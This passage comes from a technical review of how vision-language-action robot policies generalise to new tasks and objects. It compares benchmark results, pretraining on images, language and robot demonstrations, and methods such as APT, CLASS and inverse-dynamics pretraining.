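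| Model | Success, training tasks | Success, new combinations | Success, new kinds of object | L, training tasks | L, new combinations | L, new kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 62.8 | 46.7 | 26.4 | 87.6 | 81.5 | 44.1 |
| π0-FAST | 46.5 | 28.9 | 8.4 | 83.7 | 66.3 | 28.0 |
| π0 | 43.1 | 27.5 | 11.6 | 79.7 | 65.5 | 33.1 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 14.1 | 71.4 | 56.2 | 42.5 |
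| Diffusion policy | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 18.9 | 6.4 | 12.1 |

The two kinds of novelty cause different failures. Calculating from its figures, π0.5 completed a wrong task in about 9% of episodes on the training tasks and 11% on new combinations. Episodes in which it completed nothing rose more, from 28% to 43%. New combinations therefore mainly made it harder for π0.5 to finish a task, perhaps partly because eight of the 20 are longer tasks. With new kinds of object, it completed a wrong task in about a third of episodes, which was more often than it completed the right one.

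Adding more tasks to the training data did not fix this. Wilcox and colleagues added ten demonstrations of each of 736 further tasks, but π0.5's success rate with new kinds of object fell from 26.4% to 23.0%.

### VLA-GAUGE

*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested published versions of 12 VLAs without further training. All had trained on LIBERO, which is the reference for what counts as new. "In-distribution" tests are new task instances that follow LIBERO's layout rules and stay within its range of variation. "Out-of-distribution" tests introduce objects, layouts, instructions or combinations that LIBERO doesn't cover. The benchmark has 270 scenarios in six groups, and each model attempts each scenario 50 times.

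The models averaged 32.9% on the in-distribution tests and 7.2% on the out-of-distribution tests. SimpleVLA-RL scored 12.3% and 0.9%, although its reported success rate on LIBERO itself is 99.1%. π0.5 scored far higher than the rest, at 64.1% and 45.5%. Without it, the out-of-distribution average is below 4%.

Tasks that combine several skills in ways LIBERO doesn't cover were the hardest. The average success rate was 2.8%, and nine of the 12 models never succeeded, while π0.5 scored 22%. These tasks also have more steps, so the low scores can't be attributed only to a failure to use the instruction. The time limits are strict, at 1.1 times the number of steps a person needs on average, so a slow policy can fail even if it is doing the right thing.

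π0.5's 45.5% is hard to reconcile with its 1% on the different-target tests in LIBERO-PRO. One possible explanation is that LIBERO-PRO keeps the training scene, which strongly suggests the memorised movement, while many of VLA-GAUGE's scenes are new. Neither paper tests this.

A modest amount of new data can reduce at least some of these failures. From 27 scenarios in which all 12 models had failed every attempt, Xiao and colleagues chose 21 and fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations of them and on variations of those scenes. Its score on the other six, which shared no tasks with the 21, rose by 72 percentage points. Six scenarios are a small test, but the result suggests that the model could already produce much of the required movement before fine-tuning.

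### Pretraining the action expert without language

APT (action expert pretraining) is a training method meant to address the weak signal from the instruction. In many VLAs, the action expert starts with random weights, while the vision-language model attached to it is already extensively trained. Xu and colleagues argue that such an action expert learns to rely on the image first, and that its early errors damage the vision-language model's language features.

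Their method has two stages before the usual fine-tuning. In the first, the vision-language model stays frozen and the action expert learns to predict movements from images alone, which gives it the vision-action prior. This stage uses half of the robot pretraining data and 10 of the action expert's 20 attention layers. In the second stage, the researchers insert the other 10 layers between the existing ones and give the action expert the instruction as well. Features from the vision-language model enter every layer through a gate, a learned number that controls how much influence they have. The whole network then trains on all the data.

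Xu and colleagues argue that in the second stage the loss can only fall further if the network uses the instruction. But their bound also applies in this stage, so the possible gain from the instruction is as small as before. Learning from the image may compete less with learning from the instruction, because the network has already learned most of what it can from the image. The main support for the method is therefore the experiments.

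The most controlled of these is a simulated test in which the robot must pick up a named object from four. With the first stage, the method succeeded with unseen objects in 84% of episodes, compared with 56% for the same design without it. With unseen containers, the success rates were 92% and 66%. On LIBERO-PRO, the method averaged 27% with swapped positions and 28% with a different target. LangForce, a rival method that rewards actions for depending on the instruction, scored 7% and 21%, respectively.

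On a real arm, after fine-tuning on 30 demonstrations per task, APT picked and placed unseen objects in 61 of 80 trials and π0.5 in 36. This comparison is less controlled, because the models also differed in their pretraining data and in how they represented actions. On familiar objects, the two models did about equally well when the instructions for two tasks came one after the other. When one long instruction described both tasks, APT still did well, but π0.5 nearly always failed, often because it kept applying the first task to the remaining objects. In all these tests, the robot had to choose what to pick up and where to put it, using movements much like those in the demonstrations.

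### Re-binding the instruction

A policy can also fail at a task it has learned when someone rewords the instruction. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this on the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, for example by changing "turn on the stove" to "switch the stove on". A small model called VLA-Adapter succeeded in 98% of episodes with the original wording and 47% with new wordings.

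To find the cause, they ran the model on both wordings of the same task in the same scene. They then copied the language features from the original-wording run into the last block of the policy during the reworded run, which raised success from 60% to 96%. In other tests, the model's actions under a new wording were usually still closest to those for the right task. The new wording had apparently shifted the language features slightly, which was enough to disrupt the part of the network that produces actions.

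Their repair gives the action expert a more stable version of the instruction:

1. A frozen text encoder, T5, processes the instruction without the image.
2. The vision-language model receives the fixed sentence "perform the task" instead of the instruction, so it can't supply a competing signal.
3. A small trainable layer passes T5's output to the point where the model combines language, images and the state of the arm.
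4. A new action expert trains from random weights on the original demonstrations, with no reworded instructions.

Success on reworded instructions rose from 46.8% to 70.9% for VLA-Adapter and from 4.5% to 49.1% for SmolVLA, another small model. Adding T5 to VLA-Adapter without the second step gave only 47.3%, because the model still followed its old language input. π0.5, which already performed well on new wordings, also kept its normal instruction and improved only from 73.6% to 75.6%.

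In a small test on a real arm, six tasks shared the same arrangement of four objects, so the policy could not infer the task from the image. The unrepaired VLA-Adapter made the same movement whatever the instruction, and never succeeded. With the repair, it succeeded in 50% of trials with the original wording and 40% with new wording. Ambiguous scenes make the instruction useful, but the network may still fail to learn from it if the language features are in a form the action expert can't easily use.

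### What developers call a new task

The MESA and VLA-GAUGE results for π0.5 come from groups outside Physical Intelligence. The company's own examples for its newer model, π0.7, use other definitions of novelty. In the shirt-folding example, only the pairing of task and robot was new. The model had already trained on that robot for other tasks, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). In the air-fryer example, "new" meant that nobody had deliberately collected demonstrations.

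Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which announced a service for adapting the company's latest models, uses "new tasks" more loosely. Customers upload data for their own task and fine-tune a model on it, so the task may be new to the model before fine-tuning, but the robot's performance afterwards is not zero-shot.

Google DeepMind released its latest VLA in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) summarises the improvements as dexterity, reliability and safety. A model could improve in all three on familiar tasks alone, so these improvements don't indicate how often the VLA succeeds on a task without demonstrations.

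A demonstration by the robotics company Generalist comes closer to showing a new movement. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) describes how researchers taught a robot running the company's GEN-1.5 model to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When they replaced the brush with a banana, the robot swept with the banana. When they gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. They had never taught it to use either object in this task. But the company's previous model already used more than 500,000 hours of data, and it would be very hard to rule out recordings of similar movements in a collection that large.

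## What pretraining on images and language supplies

Many policies start with an image encoder pretrained on photographs or video, and a VLA starts with a whole vision-language model. The pretraining data can help a policy recognise a new mug and connect it with the word "mug", but it contains no robot actions, so the policy can't learn from it how to move the arm. In 2022 and 2023, researchers disagreed about how much a policy benefits from better recognition, and newer experiments have only partly settled the question.

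### How features carry over to a new mug

A policy with an image encoder has two parts. The encoder φ turns an image o into features, and the policy head h turns the features into an action, so a = h(φ(o)). Suppose the head never moves the gripper's target by more than 20 cm when the features change by one unit. If a blue mug's features are 0.1 units from those of a red mug in the same place, the target shifts by at most 2 cm, and the reach learned from the red mug still works. In general, for a head with sensitivity L (here 20 cm per unit):

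|h(φ(o′)) − h(φ(o))| ≤ L × |φ(o′) − φ(o)|

The inequality also sets a minimum for how much the features must change. If the mug moves 20 cm along the table, the target moves 20 cm too, so the features must change by at least one unit. The encoder therefore has to respond at least ten times as strongly to that move as to the change of colour. An encoder that gave all mug scenes the same features would ignore colour but would be useless for reaching.

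Which of these differences a network preserves depends on how it was pretrained. Classifying photographs gives red and blue mugs the same label, but it also gives a mug the same label wherever it stands. Methods such as MoCo and DINO train a network to produce similar features for altered copies of one photograph, such as cropped or recoloured versions. Masked autoencoding hides parts of an image and trains the network to fill them in, which rewards keeping colour and texture.

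*ST-WAM* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026) compared two encoders on 290 sets of three frames from LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus. In each set, two frames show the start of a task with the robot and objects in the same positions but under different visual conditions, and the third shows the end of the task. The image encoder DINOv3 gave the two starting frames an average cosine similarity of 0.904, where 1 means that the features point in the same direction. Wan-VAE, which compresses video so that a generator can reconstruct it, gave them 0.686.

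An encoder that produced similar features for everything would also score close to 1, so they ran a second comparison. In 95.2% of the sets, DINOv3 placed the visually altered starting frame closer to the other starting frame than to the final one. Wan-VAE did so in 60.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. The start and end of a task differ greatly, so this does not establish that DINOv3's features are precise enough for a grasp.

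### The dispute over training from scratch

Early results favoured pretraining. In *R3M*, Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) pretrained an encoder on Ego4D, which contains more than 3,500 hours of video of people's everyday activities. Training made frames close in time have similar features, tied the features to written descriptions of the video, and penalised features that carried unnecessary detail. They then froze the encoder and trained a small policy head by behaviour cloning. On 12 simulated tasks, R3M improved success by more than 20% over training from scratch. On a real arm in a cluttered apartment, with 20 demonstrations per task, the policy succeeded more than half the time with R3M, nearly twice as often as with CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned web images.

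A second line of work, MVP, used masked autoencoding. *Masked Visual Pre-training for Motor Control* (Xiao, Radosavovic et al., 2022) combined a frozen encoder with reinforcement learning. *Real-World Robot Learning with Masked Visual Pre-training* (Radosavovic, Xiao et al., 2022) tested masked pre-training on real robots and reported gains of up to 81% over training from scratch.

Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) objected in *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control* that such comparisons used weak from-scratch baselines. For their own baseline, they trained a small convolutional network from random initial weights and shifted each training image by a small random amount. The table shows behaviour-cloning success rates in per cent. The last column gives the best of three frozen encoders for each task, a choice that favours pretraining.

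| Task | From scratch | From scratch, shifted images | Best frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated hand, turning a pen | 22.0 | 74.8 | 81.3 |
| Simulated hand, moving a ball | 16.9 | 51.4 | 47.5 |
| Real arm, reaching | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Real arm, picking up | 25 | 55 | 35 |

The simulated policies had 100 demonstrations per task. In a separate test on other simulated tasks, the pretrained encoders did slightly better with only ten. Hansen and colleagues also suggest that image pretraining helps little on the usual benchmarks because the test scenes look like the training scenes.

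A few months later, Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex*, again found large gains from pretraining. On five simulated tabletop tasks, policies with a frozen, untrained encoder succeeded in 0.5% of attempts. Training that encoder along with the policy raised success to 49.9%, while the frozen pretrained encoders MVP and R3M reached 91.2% and 96.0%. No encoder was best everywhere, and R3M did worse than training from scratch at finding a named object in a house. Their own encoder, VC-1, learned from over 4,000 hours of first-person video plus photographs, but it beat the best earlier encoder by only 1.2% on average.

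On the simulated-hand tasks, R3M beat training from scratch by 29 percentage points in the experiment by Majumdar and colleagues and by 1 point in the one by Hansen and colleagues. Majumdar and colleagues trained a large vision transformer from scratch, which probably needs far more than 100 demonstrations to learn useful features. Their policies also received joint angles, so the encoder's size may not explain the whole difference. But the advantage of pretraining clearly depends on which network the researchers train from scratch.

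#### Which encoders cope with changed scenes?

In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) trained policies on 15 frozen encoders and tested them with new lighting, new textures and extra objects. Encoders designed for robots, such as R3M, did well in the original scenes of the ten simulated tasks. In changed scenes they did no better than encoders pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The best encoder designed for robots ranked seventh overall.

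Vision transformers tended to succeed more often in changed scenes when their attention closely followed the outlines of objects, although nobody had trained them to find outlines. Their accuracy at classifying photographs did not predict success. Burns and colleagues measured how well attention matched an object by dividing the area shared by the attention map and the object by the total area the two cover. An encoder that separates a mug from the tablecloth probably gives the policy head fewer misleading cues to rely on.

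They checked the result on a real robot that had to pick up a screwdriver after 50 demonstrations, with the screwdriver in a new place and the light from a new direction. The policy succeeded in four of ten attempts with a MoCo-v3 encoder, which follows outlines well, and in none with MVP. The Wilson intervals, 17 to 69% and 0 to 28%, overlap, but the failures differed. The policy did not find the screwdriver with MVP, while with MoCo-v3 it found the screwdriver reliably but often gripped it at the wrong point.

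Data augmentation, which alters training images, can also help policies handle changed scenes. Hansen and colleagues tested simulated bodies in scenes with randomly changed colours. A policy trained from scratch with random colour changes scored 53 out of 100, while the best policy with a frozen pretrained encoder scored 37. This test favoured augmentation because the colour changes in training closely resembled those in the test.

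### Freezing, fine-tuning and small adapters

Most of these comparisons used a frozen encoder. Freezing preserves everything the encoder learned from pictures, and training is fast because each image needs encoding only once. But if the features omit something the task requires, such as the exact angle of a handle, the policy head can't recover it. Fine-tuning all the weights lets the encoder learn to represent the angle, but it may overwrite features that would have helped with other objects.

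Adapters are a compromise. The pretrained weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only small added layers that correct the output of some of the original ones. If g(x) is the output of an original layer for input x, the corrected output is:

g(x) + U s(Dx)

The matrix D compresses x to a few numbers, s is a simple nonlinear function, and U expands the result to the original size. The added weights start close to zero, so at first the network behaves as it did after pretraining.

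*Lossless Adaptation of Pretrained Vision Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Sharma, Fantacci and colleagues, 2023) compared the three options using encoders pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives percentage success rates in simulation, averaged over three network designs.

| Tasks | Demonstrations | Frozen | Adapters | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld (tabletop) | 25 per task | 34 | 80 | 89 |
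| Franka Kitchen | 25 per task | 13 | 30 | 31 |
| Stacking odd-shaped blocks | 100,000 | 15 | 47 | 48 |

They then ran stacking policies trained only on simulated demonstrations on a real arm, where the images looked different. With one of the network designs, the fully fine-tuned encoder succeeded in 35% of attempts, adapters in 24%, an encoder trained from scratch in 5% and a frozen one in none. Even 100,000 simulated demonstrations did not make up for the lack of image pretraining. Varying the simulation's appearance during training raised adapters to 53% and full fine-tuning to 52%. They did not report results for a from-scratch policy trained with the same variation, so it is unclear how much of the gap varied images alone would have closed.

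The two groups disagree about whether fine-tuning needs augmentation. On the simulated-hand tasks, Hansen and colleagues found that fine-tuning R3M lowered success from 64% to 56% without shifted images but raised it to 81% with them. Sharma and colleagues saw large gains without augmentation, and neither paper resolves the difference. A frozen encoder was rarely the best choice in either study. In the pouring experiment in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, the policy with a frozen encoder failed completely.

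### Varied colours, cameras and objects

More recent experiments show more clearly when image pretraining helps. In *CLASS*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion policies whose encoders started from random, ImageNet or R3M weights. Each task had one version in which the colours or the camera stayed fixed and another in which they varied between demonstrations. The table gives success rates in per cent at the best of ten points during training.

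| Task | Condition | Random weights | ImageNet | R3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | Fixed colours | 89 | 92 | 89 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | Random colours | 16 | 53 | 5 |
| Stacking three blocks | Fixed camera | 86 | 94 | 84 |
| Stacking three blocks | Moving camera | 28 | 61 | 36 |
| Placing a square nut | Fixed camera | 85 | 91 | 88 |
| Placing a square nut | Moving camera | 6 | 21 | 14 |

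ImageNet weights added 3 to 8 points when the scene's appearance stayed fixed and 15 to 37 when it varied. R3M weights did worse than randomly initialised ones when colours were randomised, so the benefit depends on the kind of image pretraining.

CLASS is an extra training stage between image pretraining and behaviour cloning. It finds moments in different demonstrations that were followed by similar movements, and trains the encoder to give their images similar features. Images of a red block and a blue block that need the same push then get similar features. With this stage added, success on the random-colour task rose from 53% to 70%.

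Lee and colleagues also ran CLASS without ImageNet weights. In this test, the robot had no policy head and reused the actions recorded with the most similar training images. Success fell on all three tasks, and it fell most on the random-colour task, by 64% of the original rate. So even a method designed to group images by movement benefited from image pretraining. But the test colours came from the same random range as the training colours, so the experiment mainly measures how well a policy learns to ignore colour from limited data and doesn't test colours outside that range.

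Starting from ImageNet weights was not enough on a real arm when the camera position changed after every demonstration. Policies trained this way completed 0 to 10% of attempts on three tasks, compared with 55 to 65% after the CLASS stage.

The real-robot tests in ST-WAM come closer to testing unseen objects. The model builds on Fast-WAM, which learns to predict actions and upcoming video, with the video compressed by Wan-VAE. ST-WAM also predicts future DINOv3 features and has a component that looks up relevant features from recent frames. Wang and colleagues trained it on five tasks with 50 demonstrations each, then recoloured the objects or replaced them with others of the same shape, so the demonstrated grip still worked. Each rate in the table comes from 150 attempts.

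| Model | Original objects | Changed appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 64.7% | 25.3% |
| ST-WAM without DINOv3 prediction | 72.0% | 41.3% |
| ST-WAM | 79.3% | 62.0% |
| π0 (pretrained on robot data) | 47.3% | 35.3% |

Predicting DINOv3 features helped much more with the changed objects than with the original ones. π0 did worse overall, but when the objects changed it kept about three quarters of its original success rate, nearly as large a share as ST-WAM. Predicting image features is therefore not the only way to get this kind of robustness.

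Stable features also can't replace visual detail. On LIBERO-Plus, a version that predicted only DINOv3 features succeeded in 39.7% of episodes, compared with 51.5% for Fast-WAM. Predicting both kinds of features raised success to 66.4%, and adding the lookup of recent frames raised it to 72.8%.

### Names and relations from a vision-language model

A vision-language model adds a link between pictures and words. Training on captions and questions teaches it which part of an image matches "wine glass", or which of two cups is "the smaller one". Robot demonstrations can then teach the policy to reach for whatever matches the instruction. A policy that learns this general rule can reach for a wine glass even if no demonstration contained one. Knowing the word doesn't help if the policy instead learns to treat each training sentence as a label for one movement, as LIBERO-trained models apparently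 did.

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) showed that a vision-language model can use this knowledge to control a robot arm directly. The Google DeepMind model expresses an action as eight whole numbers: three for the gripper's change in position, three for its rotation, one for how far it opens and one for ending the episode. Each of the first seven falls into one of 256 bins, and each bin has its own text token. The model can therefore output a movement in the same way as a sentence, without any new layers.

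RT-2 continued to train on web images and questions alongside the robot data, a method called co-fine-tuning, and generalised better than when it was fine-tuned on robot data alone. Thirteen robots collected the robot data in an office kitchen over 17 months. In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 handled new objects significantly better than earlier policies. It could also place an object on a particular number or icon and pick up the smallest object, although the robot data contained no such instructions. When prompted to reason first, it chose a rock as an improvised hammer.

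Picking up the rock needs only an ordinary grasp, but hammering with it would need a different skill. Brohan and colleagues write that RT-2's physical skills remain limited to those in the robot data. The web data helped the model select where to apply a skill it already had.

### The separate shares of perception and robot data

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, measured what different starting points contribute to a VLA. They trained each version on the same demonstrations of the test tasks and varied only its initial weights. The main model was Qwen3-VL-4B with a small action head. On RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated tasks for a humanoid, the results were:

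| Starting point | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 20.3% |
| Vision-language model | 49.5% |
| Vision-language model, then perception questions | 51.5% |
| Vision-language model, then robot data | 54.0% |
| Vision-language model, then perception questions, then robot data | 55.2% |

In the perception questions, the model points to named objects or describes what the gripper is holding and can reach. The robot data comes from AgiBot World, a large collection of robot demonstrations. The perception questions alone added 2.0 points, and the robot data alone added 4.5. Together they added 5.7, slightly less than the sum of 6.5, so their benefits overlap a little.

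Each rate comes from 3,600 attempts. If the attempts are independent, differences of up to about 2.3 points could be chance, so chance could explain both the gain from perception questions alone and the last increase, from 54.0% to 55.2%. The gain from robot data is less likely to be chance, and the 29-point gain from the original vision-language model is too large to be chance. Starting from the vision-language model added 26 points on each of the other two benchmarks.

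Knowledge that only web data can supply probably does not account for all 29 points. The policy in the first row had to learn billions of weights from the benchmark's demonstrations, and a smaller network might have done better. Lin and colleagues also did not pretrain a randomly initialised model on the robot data, which could have provided part of the same benefit.

They also found that small changes to the vision-language model before action training worked best. Training it on pointing questions with LoRA, which adds a small set of weights, raised RoboCasa success from 49.5% to 50.4%. Updating all the weights on the same questions lowered success to 45.0%, and the model's score on a general image-understanding test fell from 84 to 68. The model's features were valuable, but the policy still had to adapt them for movement. When the researchers froze the vision-language model during action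 training, the small action head succeeded in at most 2% of episodes.

### How much of this helps with unseen objects?

The RoboCasa figures do not settle this question, because every version was trained on demonstrations of the test tasks. In a closer test from the same study, policies were trained on LIBERO's ten long tasks, then tested on the same tasks with the changes from LIBERO-Plus. Earlier training on pointing questions raised success on the changed tasks by 7.0 points, from 62.5 to 69.5%, but by only 3.2 points in the original scenes. Better knowledge of where things are seems to help more in unfamiliar scenes.

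To succeed with an unseen object, the policy has to find it and then handle it correctly. Suppose it finds a new mug 30% of the time and handles it correctly in 30% of those cases, so it succeeds in 9% of attempts. If pretraining on images and language lets it find the mug 90% of the time, its success rate triples to 27%. Even perfect recognition could not raise this above 30%, because success also depends on the grip and the movement.

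When the new object has nearly the same shape as the old ones, the policy can mostly reuse the demonstrated grip, and image pretraining may supply most of the benefit. This is consistent with the ST-WAM results with recoloured and replaced objects, and with the pouring experiment, where image pretraining and varied demonstrations were enough for the policy to pour with new bottles and mugs without robot pretraining.

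RT-2's results suggest that language helps a policy find a new kind of object, but in *MESA*, π0.5 completed the wrong task more often than the right one with such objects. Even a policy that reaches for the right object may fail to grip it properly, as the policy with the MoCo-v3 encoder did with the screwdriver.

None of these experiments varies image, language and robot pretraining separately in one policy and then tests it on objects missing from all the robot data, so they can't establish exactly how much each contributes. Objects missing from the robot data may still be common in web images, as wine glasses are. Pretraining on images and language would probably help less with a custom-made machine part that appears in neither the robot data nor web images.

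## Pretraining on demonstrations of related tasks

Demonstrations of other robot tasks contain robot actions, which photographs and captions lack, so pretraining on these demonstrations might teach a policy something about reaching, grasping and placing before it is trained on the new task. Under idealised assumptions, this could reduce the number of demonstrations the new task needs by a very large factor. In a large controlled comparison on a two-armed robot, the reduction was about three- to fivefold.

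### Spreading the cost of what tasks share

Suppose every task uses the same encoder φ followed by its own small policy head, so the policy for task t is a = h_t(φ(o)). Here φ stands for everything the tasks share, which can include knowledge about movement as well as about images. The argument uses five quantities:

- C is the complexity of the encoder, roughly the number of independent quantities that training has to determine.
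- k is the same for one policy head, and is much smaller than C.
- T is the number of source tasks, meaning the tasks in the pretraining data. (In the bounds on compounding error, T was the number of steps.)
- N is the number of demonstrations of each source task.
- n is the number of demonstrations of the new task.

As a rule of thumb, estimating p quantities from m independent examples leaves an error proportional to p/m. Error here means the average squared difference between the policy's action and the demonstrator's on demonstrated states, excluding the part caused by the demonstrator's own randomness. A policy trained from scratch has to estimate C + k quantities from n demonstrations, so its error is roughly proportional to C/n when k is much smaller than C.

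Pretraining determines one encoder and T heads, or C + kT quantities, from NT demonstrations. This leaves an error of C/(NT) + k/N, and learning the new head adds k/n. If each source task has at least as many demonstrations as the new task, k/N is no larger than k/n, and the errors are of this order:

from scratch: C/n

pretrained: C/(NT) + k/n

All the pretraining data contributes to learning the encoder, so the new task's demonstrations are needed only to learn its own head. An illustrative case has C = 1,000, k = 10 and 100 source tasks with 100 demonstrations each. The errors are in arbitrary units, so only their ratios matter.

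| Demonstrations of the new task | Error from scratch | Error with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.101 |

With 50 demonstrations, the pretrained policy is as accurate as a policy trained from scratch on about 3,300. Its advantage disappears at around 10,000 demonstrations, the size of the pretraining set.

Nobody can measure C and k for a real network, which usually has far more weights than there are demonstrations, so the formula can't predict how many demonstrations pretraining would save. It also gives no guarantee for zero-shot tests, because k/n is infinite when n is zero. Even with a perfect encoder, the policy has no head for the new task unless an instruction can replace it. *The Imitator Game* reports results that fit this pattern, with average success of 0.06 zero-shot and 0.51 once pretrained policies had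 ten demonstrations.

### When the argument fails

The source tasks have to be varied enough to require the features the new task needs. Suppose a good encoder would compute an object's position, height and tilt, but all the source tasks involve pushing objects along a table. Tilt never affects the right action in these tasks, so nothing in training makes the encoder keep it. If the new task is pouring, no policy head can recover the tilt from features that leave it out, and adding more pushing tasks to the pretraining data would not help.

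The argument works when the new head is a weighted combination of the source heads, because an encoder that is accurate for all the source heads is then accurate for the new one too. Theorists usually account for this by dividing the encoder's share of the error bound by a measure of the source tasks' diversity. When the source tasks hardly use some feature that the new task needs, this measure is close to zero and the bound is too large to be useful.

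This analysis also assumes that a single encoder suits both the source tasks and the new one. If none does, a mismatch b remains, and the pretrained error becomes b + C/(NT) + k/n. With b = 0.5 in the example above, training from scratch is better once there are about 1,650 demonstrations of the new task. Fine-tuning the encoder can remove the mismatch, but the policy then has to learn the encoder changes as well as a small head from the new demonstrations.

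### Cloning and inverse dynamics

The calculation assumes that training knows which task each demonstration shows. Brandfonbrener, Nachum and Bruna (2023), in *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation*, studied pretraining when this information is missing. The demonstrators knew the task, such as a goal position, but the recordings did not include it. They compared several ways of training the encoder, including these two:

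behaviour cloning: minimise the average of (a − π(φ(o)))²

inverse dynamics: minimise the average of (a − f(φ(o), φ(o′)))²

Here o′ is the observation that follows action a, and π and f are small networks. Inverse dynamics predicts the action from the observations before and after it. A robot can't choose actions this way because it doesn't have the next observation yet, but this prediction task can still train the encoder.

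Suppose, for example, that half of the tasks move a block to the left and half to the right, and nothing in the image shows which task it is. The average action is zero wherever the gripper is, so cloning with a squared error can reach its lowest loss with an encoder that ignores the image. Inverse dynamics, by contrast, needs the gripper's position in both images to infer how it moved, and that position is useful for any later task.

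Cloning can also learn confounded features. If most leftward tasks happen to take place on a red tablecloth, encoding the colour helps cloning predict the action, because the colour partly reveals the hidden task. Inverse dynamics gains nothing from the colour, because the two images already show which way the gripper went. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show in a simplified model that cloning can suffer from confounding of this general kind, while inverse dynamics efficiently recovers the ideal representation.

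They also ran experiments on six simulated datasets, with tasks such as moving a point to a goal, operating a door and doing sequences of kitchen tasks. In the default setting, they pretrained each encoder on 450 to 10,000 demonstrations, froze it, and trained a small policy head on two to ten demonstrations of one task. Inverse dynamics was the only pretraining method that consistently did better than training an encoder and policy from scratch with augmented images. Its lead was largest with the fewest demonstrations of the new task. Cloning, predicting the next observation, and contrastive training on single images did not consistently help.

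In these experiments, inverse dynamics features preserved more of the relevant information about the scene than those of the other methods. Inverse dynamics might be expected to discard anything the robot has not yet touched, since an untouched mug doesn't help to explain how the gripper moved. The tests used small policies in simulation and froze the encoder, so training the policy head could not correct bad features.

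Brandfonbrener and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Arora and others that cloning can be a sound way to pretrain a representation if the recordings identify the task. Most large robot datasets now include written instructions, which provide this information as long as the policy uses them.

### Ten demonstrations in a toy kitchen

Cloning showed little promise in an early test on a real arm. In *Pre-Training for Robots*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2022) pretrained policies on the Bridge Dataset, a public collection of demonstrations in toy kitchens. They then continued training on a mixture of that data and 10 to 15 demonstrations of a target task.

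The researchers' own method used offline reinforcement learning instead of cloning. It learns from fixed recordings how much future reward to expect after each action, and trains the policy to prefer actions with a high expected reward. The recordings had no rewards, so they assigned a reward of 1 to the last three steps of each demonstration and 0 to all other steps. The cloned policies used the same network design and data.

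The tests covered three kinds of novelty. In the first, the robot had to put a piece of toy sushi into a metal pot, after pretraining on 32 pick-and-place tasks that included the same task with a transparent orange pot. In the second, it had to open a new door after pretraining on 800 demonstrations with 12 other doors. In the third, it had to do four new tasks in a new kitchen, such as taking a croissant out of a metal bowl. The table shows how many trials succeeded.

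| Test | Cloning, target task only | Cloning, pretrained and fine-tuned | Offline RL, target task only | Offline RL, pretrained and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pot | – | 0 of 30 | – | 14 of 30 |
| New door | 7 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Four new tasks | 1 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

With the metal pot, the cloned policy scored 0 of 30 both zero-shot and after ten demonstrations. It mistook patches of the tabletop for the pot. Offline reinforcement learning improved from 2 of 30 to 14 of 30, so ten demonstrations were evidently enough to learn the task, though not for this cloned policy.

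On the four new tasks, cloning succeeded 1 time in 50 without pretraining and 6 times in 50 with it. Pretraining may have helped, but the Wilson intervals overlap (0 to 10% and 6 to 24%). Cloning on the old and new demonstrations together from the start did about as well, with 8 successes in 50.

The cloned policies usually failed by closing the gripper too early or in slightly the wrong place. Plain cloning gives every step the same weight, although a small error matters much more just before a grasp than on the way there. To test this explanation, Kumar and colleagues repeated the cloning with each action weighted by the reinforcement-learning method's estimate of how good it was. Success rose from 0 to 5 out of 10 on a cucumber task and from 3 to 6 out of 10 on the croissant task, close to the results of the full method. Most of the full method's advantage over plain cloning therefore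 seems to come from identifying which moments matter. The experiment predates ACT and Diffusion Policy, and later cloned policies have gained much more from pretraining.

### The Toyota Research Institute study

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (preprint 2025, later published in a journal) is the most careful comparison of this kind. The TRI team calls a policy pretrained on many robot tasks a "large behavior model". The team asked how much this pretraining adds when everything else stays the same.

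All the policies are diffusion policies with the same network design, and all start with CLIP's pretrained image encoder. Only the single-task policies lack robot pretraining, so the comparison measures the effect of that pretraining alone. The single-task policies trained for 100,000 steps on each real task, while the policies with robot pretraining were fine-tuned for 30,000, so a shortage of training steps is unlikely to explain the single-task results.

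The pretraining data add up to about 1,700 hours:

| Source | Hours |
|---|---|
| Public robot datasets (Open X-Embodiment) | about 1,150 |
| The team's own two-armed robots | 468 |
| Simulation | 45 |
| Hand-held grippers | 32 |

The public data played a smaller role in training than its hours imply. The TRI team drew about half of each training batch from its own robots, and a little under a quarter each from simulation and the public datasets. When a public recording had no instruction, the team used "do something useful". The task was therefore hidden in those recordings, as in the experiments by Brandfonbrener and colleagues.

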